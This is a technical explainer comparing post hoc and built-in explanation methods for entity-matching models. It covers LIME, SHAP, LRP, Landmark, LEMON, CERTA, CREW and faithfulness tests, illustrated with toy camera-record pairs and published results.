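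This solves the interaction problem for pair A. With the right-hand record fixed, the left-hand "sony" always has a copy to match, so removing it always lowers the output by 0.2. Removing the left-hand "dsc100" always lowers it by 0.6. A linear surrogate can reproduce these effects exactly, so LIME gives 0.2 and 0.6 at any kernel width, and SHAP gives the same values. The explanation for the right-hand record has the same scores. The scores in each explanation add up to the full 0.8, so adding the two explanations together would count every agreement twice.

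Holding one record fixed doesn't remove interactions within the other record. If a matcher returned 0.9 only when the brand and the code both agreed, the effect of removing "sony" would still depend on whether "dsc100" was present.

For non-matches, Landmark first appends the words of the fixed record to the record that LIME will alter. When the fixed record is "nikon d5", the left-hand record of pair B becomes "sony dsc100 nikon d5", and the score rises to 0.9. LIME then removes words from this longer record and gives 0.2 to "nikon", 0.6 to "d5" and zero to "sony" and "dsc100". So the left-hand record would have matched better if it had contained "nikon" and, above all, "d5".

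*Landmark Explanation* (Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two Sony camera cases that have the product codes "lcjthcw" and "lcs-csl". No word stands out until the other record's words are appended. The explanation of the left-hand record then gives "case" a positive score and "lcjthcw" a negative one. The appended "lcs-csl" also has a positive score, so having the other product's code would have pushed the left-hand record towards a match.

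The matcher is a logistic regression that measures how many three-letter sequences two fields have in common, as a share of all the sequences in either field. Any unmatched word lowers this share, and another string as long as "lcjthcw" would probably lower it about as much. The scores may be accurate, but they don't show why the matcher responds to that word, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that it recognises product codes.

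Baraldi and colleagues call an explanation of a non-match "interesting" if removing all the words with negative scores turns the pair into a match. On Walmart-Amazon, 95.5% of the explanations with appended words passed this test, while none from ordinary LIME did. On DBLP-ACM, a dataset of publications, only 3% of the explanations with appended words passed.

The test seems to favour Landmark, because Landmark starts from a record that already contains the other record's words. On pair B, this longer record scores 0.9 with no words removed. Ordinary LIME starts from the original record, where removing words cannot flip the decision.

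Landmark also makes LIME less local, because its starting point for a non-match is an artificial record containing the words of two products. Barlaug's main concern is where Landmark puts the added words. It always puts them at the end of the corresponding field, but product titles often begin with the brand, and a matcher may be sensitive to word order. In dirty data, the corresponding field may also be the wrong one.

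### LEMON scores what a word could have added

Barlaug's method, LEMON, also explains one record at a time. Its main innovation is that each word can be in one of three states:

- **Present:** the word stays where it is.
- **Absent:** LEMON removes it.
- **Matched:** LEMON keeps the word and also copies it into the other record.

LEMON makes versions of the pair with random combinations of these states and runs the matcher on each. It then fits a linear surrogate with two coefficients per word, one for removing the word and one for copying it, both relative to leaving it alone. The first coefficient, with its sign reversed, is the word's contribution, as in LIME. The second is the word's attribution potential, which estimates how much the word would raise the match score if the other record also contained it.

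For the left-hand words of the two toy pairs, this gives:

| Pair | Word | Contribution | Attribution potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (match) | sony | 0.2 | 0 |
| A (match) | dsc100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B (non-match) | sony | 0 | 0.2 |
| B (non-match) | dsc100 | 0 | 0.6 |

In pair A, both words already have a match, so another copy adds nothing. In pair B, neither word contributes, but both could have contributed. A coloured bar shows each word's contribution and a grey extension shows its potential, so users can read matches and non-matches in the same way.

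LEMON tries a copied word in several places in the other record and keeps the place with the highest match score, so the attribution potential is a best case. If the two records have the same fields, LEMON chooses the corresponding field about half the time, so it can still find a better place when a value is in the wrong field. The attribution potential also measures the effect of adding a word while the conflicting word stays in place. After LEMON copies "dsc100", the right-hand record of pair B reads "nikon d5 dsc100" or something similar, with two model codes. The toy matcher accepts this, but a matcher that penalised conflicting codes might not, even if replacing "d5" with "dsc100" would have flipped its decision.

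LEMON addresses the sensitivity problem by choosing the unit size automatically. It starts with single words and checks whether the scores imply a way to flip the decision. For pair B, the surrogate predicts that copying "dsc100" will raise the score from 0.1 to 0.7. LEMON requires a margin of 0.1 past the threshold of 0.5, so this prediction passes. LEMON then makes the change and runs the matcher to check that the real score also passes the threshold by that margin. If either check fails, it doubles the unit size to two consecutive words, then four, and so on up to whole fields. If no size passes both checks, it keeps the one that came closest.

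An explanation shows five units per record by default. Five words are often enough when a product's code decides the match, but two records of the same song may need five longer phrases.

With these additions, LEMON takes more computation than LIME. It makes 500 to 3,000 altered copies of each record, and it can run the matcher up to ten times on a copy with added words to try the words in different places. It may then have to repeat the process with larger units. Barlaug could usually produce an explanation within a few seconds, but his matcher used BERT-Mini, a very small language model.

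### Can people use the explanations to flip a decision?

Barlaug tested whether an explanation helps a user find a small edit that changes the matcher's decision. He began with simulated users, programs that choose the smallest set of edits that should flip the decision according to the scores. With LIME or SHAP, the program can only remove words. With LEMON it can also copy them, and with Landmark it can append them.

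The test has two parts. Recall is the share of explanations that suggest a way to flip the decision, and precision is the share of those suggestions that work. The table shows their harmonic mean, averaged over 13 datasets, for a Ditto-style matcher built on RoBERTa:

| Method | Matches | Non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| SHAP | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Landmark | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| LEMON | 0.93 | 0.74 |

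(Barlaug gave LIME and SHAP the benefit of explaining one record at a time, so ordinary LIME and SHAP might do worse on matches.)

The low scores for non-matches come mainly from explanations that identify no change expected to flip the prediction. On the BERT-Mini matcher, LIME identified such a change for only 4% of non-matches, but 93% of those changes worked. LEMON identified one for 83% of non-matches, and 85% of those changes worked. Without attribution potential, LEMON's recall on non-matches fell to 12%, so most of its advantage comes from copying words.

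The comparison is somewhat circular, because LEMON chooses its unit size by checking whether its suggested edit flips the decision, which is nearly what the test measures. But this explains only part of the result. When Barlaug restricted LEMON to single words, it still suggested a flip for 56% of non-matches, and 97% of those suggestions worked.

Choosing the unit size automatically also helps SHAP, though mostly with matches. On the BERT-Mini matcher, it raised SHAP's score from 0.71 to 0.91 for matches, but only from 0.12 to 0.18 for non-matches. Barlaug left open how to add attribution potential to SHAP.

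He then ran the test with people from the research platform Prolific who had no background in computer science or entity matching. Fifty people saw explanations from LIME and another 50 saw ones from LEMON. Each person saw one match and one non-match from each dataset and tried to flip the BERT-Mini matcher's decision with the smallest possible change. For matches, the average success rate was 0.54 with LIME and 0.63 with LEMON. For non-matches, it was 0.15 with LIME and 0.49 with LEMON.

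People who saw LEMON's explanations often made larger edits, and a larger edit can make a flip more likely. This could account for some of the improvement, but on several datasets the edits were about the same size and the success rate still rose sharply:

| Non-matches in | Success with LIME | Success with LEMON | Edit distance with LIME | Edit distance with LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 0.14 | 0.73 | 35 | 36 |
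| Walmart-Amazon | 0.24 | 0.58 | 19 | 17 |
| Fodors-Zagats (restaurants) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 17 | 16 |
| DBLP-ACM | 0.06 | 0.23 | 35 | 64 |

Publications were hard for both groups because non-matching ones tend to differ in several fields at once, so copying one or two words isn't enough to change the matcher's prediction. Matching companies were also hard because their long descriptions share so many details that people had to delete a great deal before the prediction changed. The success rate for matching companies was only 0.14 with LIME and 0.29 with LEMON, even though the average edit distance with LEMON was 556.

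This is better evidence than a survey of which explanation people prefer, because participants had to predict how the matcher would behave. But it doesn't show that LEMON is better than Landmark for human readers. Barlaug left Landmark out because its developers hadn't proposed a way to show its explanations to users, and it scores every word.

### CERTA borrows values from a third record

Copying words between the two records can create strange text, such as a camera description with two model codes. CERTA avoids some of this by taking complete field values from a third record. It doesn't fit a surrogate. *Explaining Entity Matching Models with CREW* (Benassi, Contalbo and colleagues, 2025), which compares several of these methods, calls CERTA's approach probabilistic.

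To explain a decision about a left-hand and a right-hand record, CERTA works as follows:

1. It looks for other records in the left-hand catalogue that get the opposite decision when paired with the same right-hand record. These are the support records.
2. It copies values from a support record into the left-hand record, trying different sets of fields, and notes which sets flip the decision.
3. It scores each field by the share of flips in which that field was among those copied.
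4. It does the same for the right-hand record, with support records from the right-hand catalogue.

For pair B, suppose the left-hand catalogue also contains a record "nikon d5", which matches the right-hand one. Copying only its brand gives "nikon dsc100", which scores 0.3 against "nikon d5" and doesn't flip the decision. Copying only its code gives "sony d5", which scores 0.7 and flips it. Copying both gives a score of 0.9, which also flips it. The code was involved in both flips, so it scores 1. The brand was involved in one, so it scores 1/2, even though it never changes the toy matcher's decision.

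The published description of CERTA includes a larger example, with three fields (name, description and price) and four support records:

| Support record | Sets of fields that flip the decision | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every set except price alone | 6 |
| Second | Name alone, and every set of two or three fields | 5 |
| Third | Every set that includes the name | 4 |
| Fourth | Every set of two or three fields | 4 |

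There are 19 flips. The name is involved in 15 of them, so its score is 15/19, or 0.79. The price is involved in 11 and scores 0.58. The description is involved in 12 and should score 12/19, or 0.63, although the published example gives it 13/19.

The price gets a high score even though copying it alone never flips the decision. This is because CERTA credits a field for every set containing it that flips the decision, including sets that would have done so without it. With the first support record, for example, copying the name is enough to flip the decision, but when the name and price are copied together, the flip also counts toward the price's score.

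We can separate these cases by counting only the flips that would fail if the field were left out. We can also compute Shapley values from the same data, counting each flip as 1 and averaging over the four support records.

| Field | Flips that include it | CERTA score | Flips that fail without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 15 | 0.79 | 11 | 0.625 |
| Description | 12 | 0.63 | 5 | 0.25 |
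| Price | 11 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.125 |

All three measures rank the fields in the same order, but CERTA makes them look much closer in importance. A field with no influence would score 1/2, because every successful set that contains it has a successful counterpart without it. The price's score of 0.58 is only slightly higher. CERTA ranks the fields by their part in flipping the decision, but its scores are never negative, so they don't separate evidence for a match from evidence against it.

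CERTA uses the same flips to find a counterfactual, which is an edited pair that gets the opposite decision. It picks the set of fields that flips the decision when copied from the largest share of support records, and takes the smallest set if several tie. In the example, copying the name alone flips the decision with three of the four support records, but copying it with either of the other fields does so with all four, so CERTA would choose one of those two sets.

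The resulting pair can be odd even though each value comes from a real record. For example, DeepER, an early neural matcher, scored two listings of the same Sony home-theatre system at 0.01. CERTA raised the score to 0.54 by replacing one listing's description with that of a Denon CD changer. A person wouldn't suggest this edit, but it shows that the wrong product's description made DeepER more likely to predict a match.

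CERTA uses only the matcher's decisions, not its probabilities, so it could explain a language model that answers just "yes" or "no", which LIME and SHAP normally can't do. But it also needs other records from the catalogues, and has to run the matcher on them to find those that get the opposite decision. When the original decision is a non-match, there may be few or no such records. CERTA then makes more by cutting words from the beginning or end of fields, so some of the values it uses are not real ones.

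Testing every set of fields would take too long for records with many fields. CERTA therefore assumes that if copying some fields flips the decision, copying more fields from the same support record will flip it too. If copying the name alone flips the decision, for example, CERTA can skip the three larger sets that include the name. Its main limitation is that, like Mojito's copy mode, it scores whole fields, so it can't single out the model code in a long title.

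### CREW groups related words

A field can also contain evidence both for and against a match. Benassi and colleagues give the example of two remixes of the song "Stars Come Out", one by Mason and one by Francis. The titles share the name of the song but differ in the remix, so a single score for the title would mix the two kinds of evidence. Scores for individual words would separate them, but a long record would then have dozens of scores.

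Benassi, Guerra and colleagues (2024) introduced CREW (Cluster of RElated Words) as a compromise in *Explaining Entity Matching with Clusters of Words*. CREW divides the words of both records into groups and gives each group one score. It decides which words belong together from three kinds of information:

- **Meaning:** words with similar BERT embeddings are more likely to share a group.
- **Field:** words from different fields incur a fixed penalty.
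- **Importance:** words with similar LIME scores are more likely to share a group, and words with opposite signs are pushed apart.

If two words have LIME scores $i_1$ and $i_2$, their similarity in importance is

$$\frac{\text{sign}(i_1)}{\text{sign}(i_2)}\cdot\frac{\min(|i_1|,|i_2|)}{\max(|i_1|,|i_2|)}\cdot\frac{|i_1|+|i_2|}{2}$$

The first factor gives the sign, the second measures how close the scores are in size, and the third gives more weight to influential words. With LIME's default scores for pair A (0.08 per brand word and 0.37 per code word), the formula gives 0.37 for the two codes, 0.08 for the two brands and 0.05 for a brand and a code. Importance alone therefore hardly distinguishes the two brands from a mixed pair, so CREW has to rely on meaning.

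CREW combines the three kinds of information into a positive or negative link between every two words. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of words with positive links inside them and negative links between them. Finally, CREW runs LIME again, removing whole groups. It joins the words of a group with a special character so that LIME treats them as one word, and splits them before they reach the matcher.

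If CREW groups the two copies of "sony" and the two copies of "dsc100" in pair A, the groups get the correct scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Unlike WYM's decision units, CREW's groups can contain any number of words and can explain an existing matcher.

CREW doesn't solve the non-match problem, because it still relies on removing words. On pair B, every group of words scores zero. The importance formula gives no value there, because all the word scores are zero and so its divisor is zero too.

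Benassi and colleagues evaluated how easy the explanations were to understand by asking GPT-4o-mini to compare them in pairs. They ran each comparison in both orders because language models can be biased towards whichever option comes first. On average, CREW won about 450 comparisons per dataset, LIME 370 and Mojito 210. GMASK, a word-grouping method designed for a different language task, won 150. CREW did worst on the beer and restaurant datasets, whose descriptions are short, probably because grouping helps less when there are few words to read.

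However, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to penalise explanations that focused on irrelevant fields or overlooked important ones, so the test measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. CREW also took about 10 seconds longer per explanation than the other methods.

### MINUN gives an edited pair instead of scores

Wang and Li (2022) developed MINUN, which explains a decision with a counterfactual. It has two algorithms for efficiently searching a set of possible edits designed for entity matching. For pair B, a counterfactual could be "sony dsc100" and "nikon dsc100", which the toy matcher scores at 0.7.

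Wang and Li test explanations by giving them to a "student" model trained to imitate the matcher and measuring how much the student improves. The student can use explanations in different formats, so they could compare counterfactuals with relevance scores. They report that MINUN did significantly better than LIME and SHAP and was also more scalable.

Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the matcher on the edited pair, but it contains less information than a set of scores. The edited pair shows that changing the code is enough to produce a match, but not that a shared brand would have added another 0.2 or that changing the brand alone would have left the decision the same.

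## How do relevance scores differ from LIME and SHAP scores?

LRP, WYM, LIME and SHAP all give signed scores to parts of an input. LRP and WYM calculate these scores from values inside the model, whereas LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. The methods also differ in which units they usually score, what they compare the prediction with, and whether their scores add up to the prediction.

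| | LRP | WYM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | The output, passed back through the network layer by layer | A built-in scoring network, then the final classifier's coefficients | The coefficients of a linear model fitted to altered copies | A unit's average gain over all orders of adding the units |
| Usual unit | Word or piece of a word | Pair of similar words, or an unmatched word | Word | Word |
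| Measured against | Zero | The final classifier's intercept | Nearby copies with words missing | An empty or other reference input |
| Do the scores add up? | To the output, if the biases' shares count too | To the log-odds of a match minus the intercept, if the classifier is a logistic regression | Usually not | To the output minus the output at the baseline |
| Access needed | Weights and internal values | The matcher has to be WYM | Outputs only | Outputs only, for Kernel SHAP |
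| Cost per explanation | One forward and one backward pass | About a twentieth of a second, including the prediction | 5,000 model runs by default | $2^d$ runs for exact values, often about 1,000 for estimates |

On pair A, where both records read "sony dsc100", basic LRP gives each "sony" a score of 0.2, SHAP gives it 0.1, and LIME gives it about 0.08 at its default settings. WYM would give the two copies one joint score.

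### Principle and habit

Some of these differences reflect only how the methods are usually used. LIME and SHAP can score any units that a user can switch on and off, including pairs of words, and CREW runs LIME on groups of words. BiLRP turns LRP scores into pair scores for models that encode the two texts separately.

SHAP can also use the model's internal structure, because it defines a target, the Shapley value, but leaves open how to compute it. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, so it avoids running the model on every subset of features.

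A difference of principle is that LIME and SHAP depend only on what the model outputs, while LRP also depends on how the network computes it. Rewriting the toy matcher's brand neuron as $\text{ReLU}(2b_1 + b_2 - 2)$, as before, leaves every match score unchanged but changes some of the relevance scores:

| Method | Left and right "sony", original neuron | Left and right "sony", new neuron |
|---|---|---|
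| LIME, default kernel | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.13 and 0.07 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.2 |

Whether this is a flaw depends on the explanation's purpose. The network weights the two sides differently, but that difference never affects a record, so it doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the matcher treats records. It might matter to someone studying the network itself.

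Unlike LIME, SHAP and LRP scores, WYM's scores help produce the prediction. LRP works inside the network, but it is still post hoc because it starts from a finished prediction and applies rules that a researcher chose. LRP can explain many existing networks, while WYM can explain only its own predictions.

### When different methods give the same scores

Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and LRP with a negligible stabiliser give the same scores for a linear model when the baseline is zero. The methods also agreed in practice on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed almost independently. In a matcher, single words can't contribute independently, because the evidence lies in agreements between words.

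SHAP belongs to this group only if its baseline is also zero. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give each feature's score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the investment example, 1,050 euros of the final capital came from the first investment and 200 from the second. If the average investor puts 500 euros into the first and 20 into the second, their SHAP scores are 525 and 0, because the amount put into the second is exactly average.

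**LRP and gradient times input** agree if ReLU is the network's only activation function and LRP's stabiliser is negligible. At each neuron, LRP uses the ratio of output to input, while the gradient uses the derivative. For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Sarpong and Commey also require that the network have no biases, but the toy matcher has biases and the two methods still agree on pair A. Ancona and colleagues require no biases for a different result, the equivalence of LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.

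With other activation functions, LRP can give very inaccurate scores. A sigmoid neuron with an input of 0.01 outputs about 0.5, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. The equivalence also doesn't cover transformers, because they multiply activations together and use softmax.

Kernel SHAP is LIME with a particular kernel and no complexity penalty. It computes Shapley values exactly only if it uses every subset of the units.

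Lundberg and Lee show that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if its baseline is the average input, the features are independent and the model is linear. This is a reason to try DeepLIFT as a fast approximation, but it may be inaccurate because neural networks aren't linear. For example, DeepLIFT and SHAP differ on the new brand neuron.

### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable, so by "disagreement" they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs.

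The team then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a news classifier, they took each method's top 11 words and calculated, for each pair of methods, the share of words that held the same rank in both lists. It was under 10% for most pairs. The measure is strict, because the rankings A-B-C-D and B-C-D-A contain the same words but score zero. Rank correlations over all the words were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others.

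On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both scored the same large regions of each image, and a few large regions are easier to rank consistently than dozens of words. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

For text, the choice of unit also affects how much methods disagree. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that different methods systematically highlight different classes of words, but that much of the disagreement disappears when the comparison uses whole phrases. For example, if one method highlights "camera" and another highlights "digital", they still agree on the phrase "digital camera".

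Two methods can also agree well on the top-ranked word but much less on the next few. *PLEX* (2025) compares LIME with a method that needs no altered copies of the input, using a model that detects emotions in text. The two methods chose the same top word almost 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%.

None of these tests involved comparing two texts. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, included a task close to entity matching, which is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

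| Methods compared | Model | IMDb film reviews | Quora question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | LSTM | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | LSTM | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Agreement for the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, was much lower on question pairs. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, it was low on both tasks. Ditto is also a transformer that compares two texts, so there is little reason to expect better agreement for it.

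Near-ties may account for some of this. In pair A, the two copies of "sony" should get the same score, so a tiny error determines which ranks higher. Two matching records contain many such repeated words, and a rank correlation counts every arbitrary reversal as a disagreement.

### WYM and Landmark

Baraldi and colleagues compared WYM's impact scores with explanations from Landmark, the version of LIME that holds one record fixed. They used 100 pairs of records, half of them matches, from each of 12 datasets, and averaged Landmark's word scores to get a score for each decision unit. The average correlation was 0.577 for matches and 0.348 for non-matches. The paper doesn't name the matcher that Landmark explained, but the comparison makes most sense if it was WYM.

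Correlations of 0.577 and 0.348 correspond to about a third and an eighth of the variance in common, so most of the variation is unexplained. Baraldi and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the many differences between non-matching records. Several subsets of these differences would be enough for a "non-match" decision, so it is hard to say which ones contributed most.

The two scores also measure different things, so they can differ even when both are correct. Suppose WYM gives the pair of "sony"s an impact of 0.1 and would give an unmatched "sony" −0.5. When Landmark deletes one copy, the other becomes unmatched, so the pair's 0.1 is replaced by −0.5 and the total falls by 0.6. Only Landmark's score predicts this effect of deleting the word.

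Sampling noise could lower the correlation further, because Landmark used only 100 altered copies per record. For non-matches, Landmark also starts from a record with the other record's words added, while WYM scores the original pair.

### Does disagreement mean that a method is wrong?

A disagreement between two methods often reveals nothing about the model, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods use the same baseline and remove features in the same way. In pair A, for example, SHAP gives the left-hand "sony" 0.1 because it compares the pair with two empty records, while Landmark gives it 0.2 because it keeps the right-hand record and empties only the left-hand one.

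*GRANITE* (2026) gives two main reasons why methods disagree. They differ in how they handle joint effects, such as the agreement between the two copies of "sony", and in how they handle correlated features, such as a brand and a code that always occur together.

In an experiment by Ancona and colleagues on a handwritten zero, integrated gradients and occlusion succeeded at different tasks. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion didn't. When the team removed pixels in order of their scores, removing the pixels occlusion scored highest lowered the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, the output had fallen further with integrated gradients. The empty area as a whole affects the output, though each of its pixels has little effect alone.

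Some disagreement between the methods does come from error, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) adds up each method's scores and tests how well the totals reproduce the model's outputs. SHAP's $R^2$, the share of variation in the outputs that the totals explain, was 0.258 higher than LIME's. Most of this gap came from scale, because a penalty in LIME's regression shrinks its coefficients. Refitting the scale changed LIME's $R^2$ by more than 0.2 and SHAP's by 0.025.

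Neely and colleagues also found an average correlation of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two methods meant to approximate Shapley values. They conclude only that the two aren't interchangeable, but if both are meant to approximate the same values, at least one must often approximate them poorly.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their scores are accurate, although *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats it as the most informative case. With an empty pair as the baseline, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and LRP agree perfectly on pair B, the non-match, but only because they all fail in the same way and give every word a score of zero.

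Many users have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to data scientists and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Are a model's own scores more trustworthy?

One way to avoid choosing among these methods is to use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for this in 2019, and Zhong, Chen and Rudin restate it in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025). They argue that post hoc explanations are often unfaithful, and usually incomplete because they list a few important variables without showing how the model combines them. When the model is a short list of rules, people can read the whole decision procedure. They consider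 this essential for decisions such as loans, where US law entitles a rejected applicant to a specific reason.

In a similar argument for WYM, Baraldi and colleagues say that a post hoc method only approximates the matcher's behaviour, so its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input, so a post hoc explanation depends on which model training produced. This argument is weaker, because faithful explanations of two matchers should differ if one relies on the product code and the other on the price. Built-in scores have the same problem, since two training runs of WYM could also produce different scores.

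There are three main replies to the case for built-in explanations.

**The scores can be as opaque as the model.** Rudin's argument is strongest for models like a short list of rules, which a person can check from start to finish. WYM is only partly like this, because a neural network produces the relevance scores that its final classifier adds up. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) points out that many supposedly interpretable designs, including attention, turned out not to give faithful explanations. According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), no formal criterion exists for testing whether a model is inherently explainable. Researchers assume that some kinds of model are, such as regressions and decision trees, and LIME relies on the same assumption when it explains a network with a linear surrogate.

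**Accuracy may be lower.** Zhong and colleagues say that modern rule-based models can be about as accurate as black boxes, but their examples are loan and insurance decisions, which use clean features such as income and age. Product descriptions are harder to work with. The version of WYM whose scores add up exactly has an average F1 about 0.1 lower than Ditto's. A shop that chose WYM over Ditto would get more wrong decisions, but it could partly check the explanations.

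**A faithful explanation can still mislead.** Zhong and colleagues want lenders to be able to explain decisions without letting competitors copy the model, so their method adds true but unnecessary conditions to an explanation. In their example, the real rule rejects everyone with an income under $5,000, but a 19-year-old applicant might read that the reason was "income under $5,000 and age 20 or under". This explanation is faithful under their definition because everyone who meets both conditions is rejected. But the applicant could reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that waiting until 21 would help.

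Developers can also manipulate scores that come from inside a network. If the toy matcher's brand neuron becomes $\text{ReLU}(10b_1 + b_2 - 10)$, every pair of records keeps its match score, but basic LRP now gives the left-hand "sony" a score of 2. Each "dsc100" gets only 0.6, even though the brand never changes a decision. LIME and SHAP scores would stay the same. But Krishna and colleagues cite research in which adversarial attacks made both methods produce misleading explanations.

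## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not the model is right. Most tests change the input and check whether the output responds as the relevance scores imply. Different tests can favour different explanations of the same prediction, because there are several ways to interpret the scores as claims about the model.

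### Faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful unless they already understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Checking explanations against words that annotators marked as important also relies on human judgement. A model can make a mistake for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation has to give that reason.

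They also warn against judging explanations by how well users perform with them. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, rather than asking only whether it is faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it fails. A method might be accurate enough for film reviews but not for pairs of records.

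They found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without defending:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons about them similarly.
- Each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

If models with the same predictions must reason alike, then basic LRP and integrated gradients are unfaithful, because rewriting the toy matcher's brand neuron changed their relevance scores without changing any match score. The assumption that words contribute independently fails for pair A ("sony dsc100" twice), where each "sony" matters only because of the other. Tests that remove words usually make this assumption, which causes problems in several examples below.

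### Removing the chosen words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues introduced two common tests in *ERASER* (2020). Both apply to a set of words $R$ that an explanation picks out as important, such as the words with the highest relevance scores. If $s$ is the model's score for the class it predicted, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

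High comprehensiveness is good, because removing important words should lower the score. Low sufficiency is good, because the important words alone should nearly preserve the score. For pair A, which the toy matcher scores at 0.9, three possible choices of two words give:

| Words chosen | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies of "dsc100" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
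| Both copies of "sony" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The whole left-hand record | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two codes are the natural explanation and have the best sufficiency. But the left-hand record has the best comprehensiveness, because removing one copy of each word breaks both agreements, and the worst sufficiency, because one record alone has nothing to match.

Neither test works on pair B ("sony dsc100" and "nikon d5"). The matcher's score for "non-match" is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and no deletion changes it, so every choice of words, including no words at all, gets 0 on both tests. These results contradict each other, because a 0 suggests that the explanation missed everything if the test is comprehensiveness, but nothing if it is sufficiency.

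### Deletion and insertion curves

The choice of how many words to remove is arbitrary, so other tests remove them one at a time. A deletion curve plots the model's score as words are removed, most relevant first. If the ranking is good, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the most relevant words first, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly and the area under it large.

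A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in score over the first $L$ removals:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x \text{ without the top } k \text{ words})\bigr]$$

Achtibat and colleagues also tested AttnLRP by removing the least relevant words first. This produces the same inputs as the insertion curve, in reverse order.

The two curves can favour different rankings of pair A's words. The table gives the average match score along each curve, including both ends:

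| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both codes, then both brands | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Left code, left brand, right code, right brand | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Once the left-hand code has been removed, removing the right-hand one does no further damage. The deletion test therefore gives a better score to a ranking that puts a brand word next, even though the two codes matter equally.

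### Predicting the size of the change

None of the tests so far uses the sizes of the relevance scores, only their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict how much the output changes. For a set of removed words $S$ drawn from some chosen distribution, and relevance scores $\phi_i$,

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \bigl[s(x) - s(x \text{ without } S)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

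Lower is better, and the result depends heavily on which words the tester removes together. On pair A, occlusion gives each brand word 0.2 and each code word 0.6, while the Shapley values are half as large:

| What the tester removes | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both brands, or both codes | 0.20 | 0 |

Occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of deleting one word, and Shapley values perfectly predict the effect of deleting a matched pair.

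Faithfulness correlation is a less strict test. The tester removes random sets of a fixed size from the input and calculates the correlation between the sum of their relevance scores and the drop in output. Because correlation ignores scale, occlusion and Shapley values get the same result on pair A. The correlation is 1 when single words are removed but only 0.52 when two are removed at a time. This is because removing a brand and a code together lowers the output by 0.8, more than removing both codes does.

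### Models whose reasons are known

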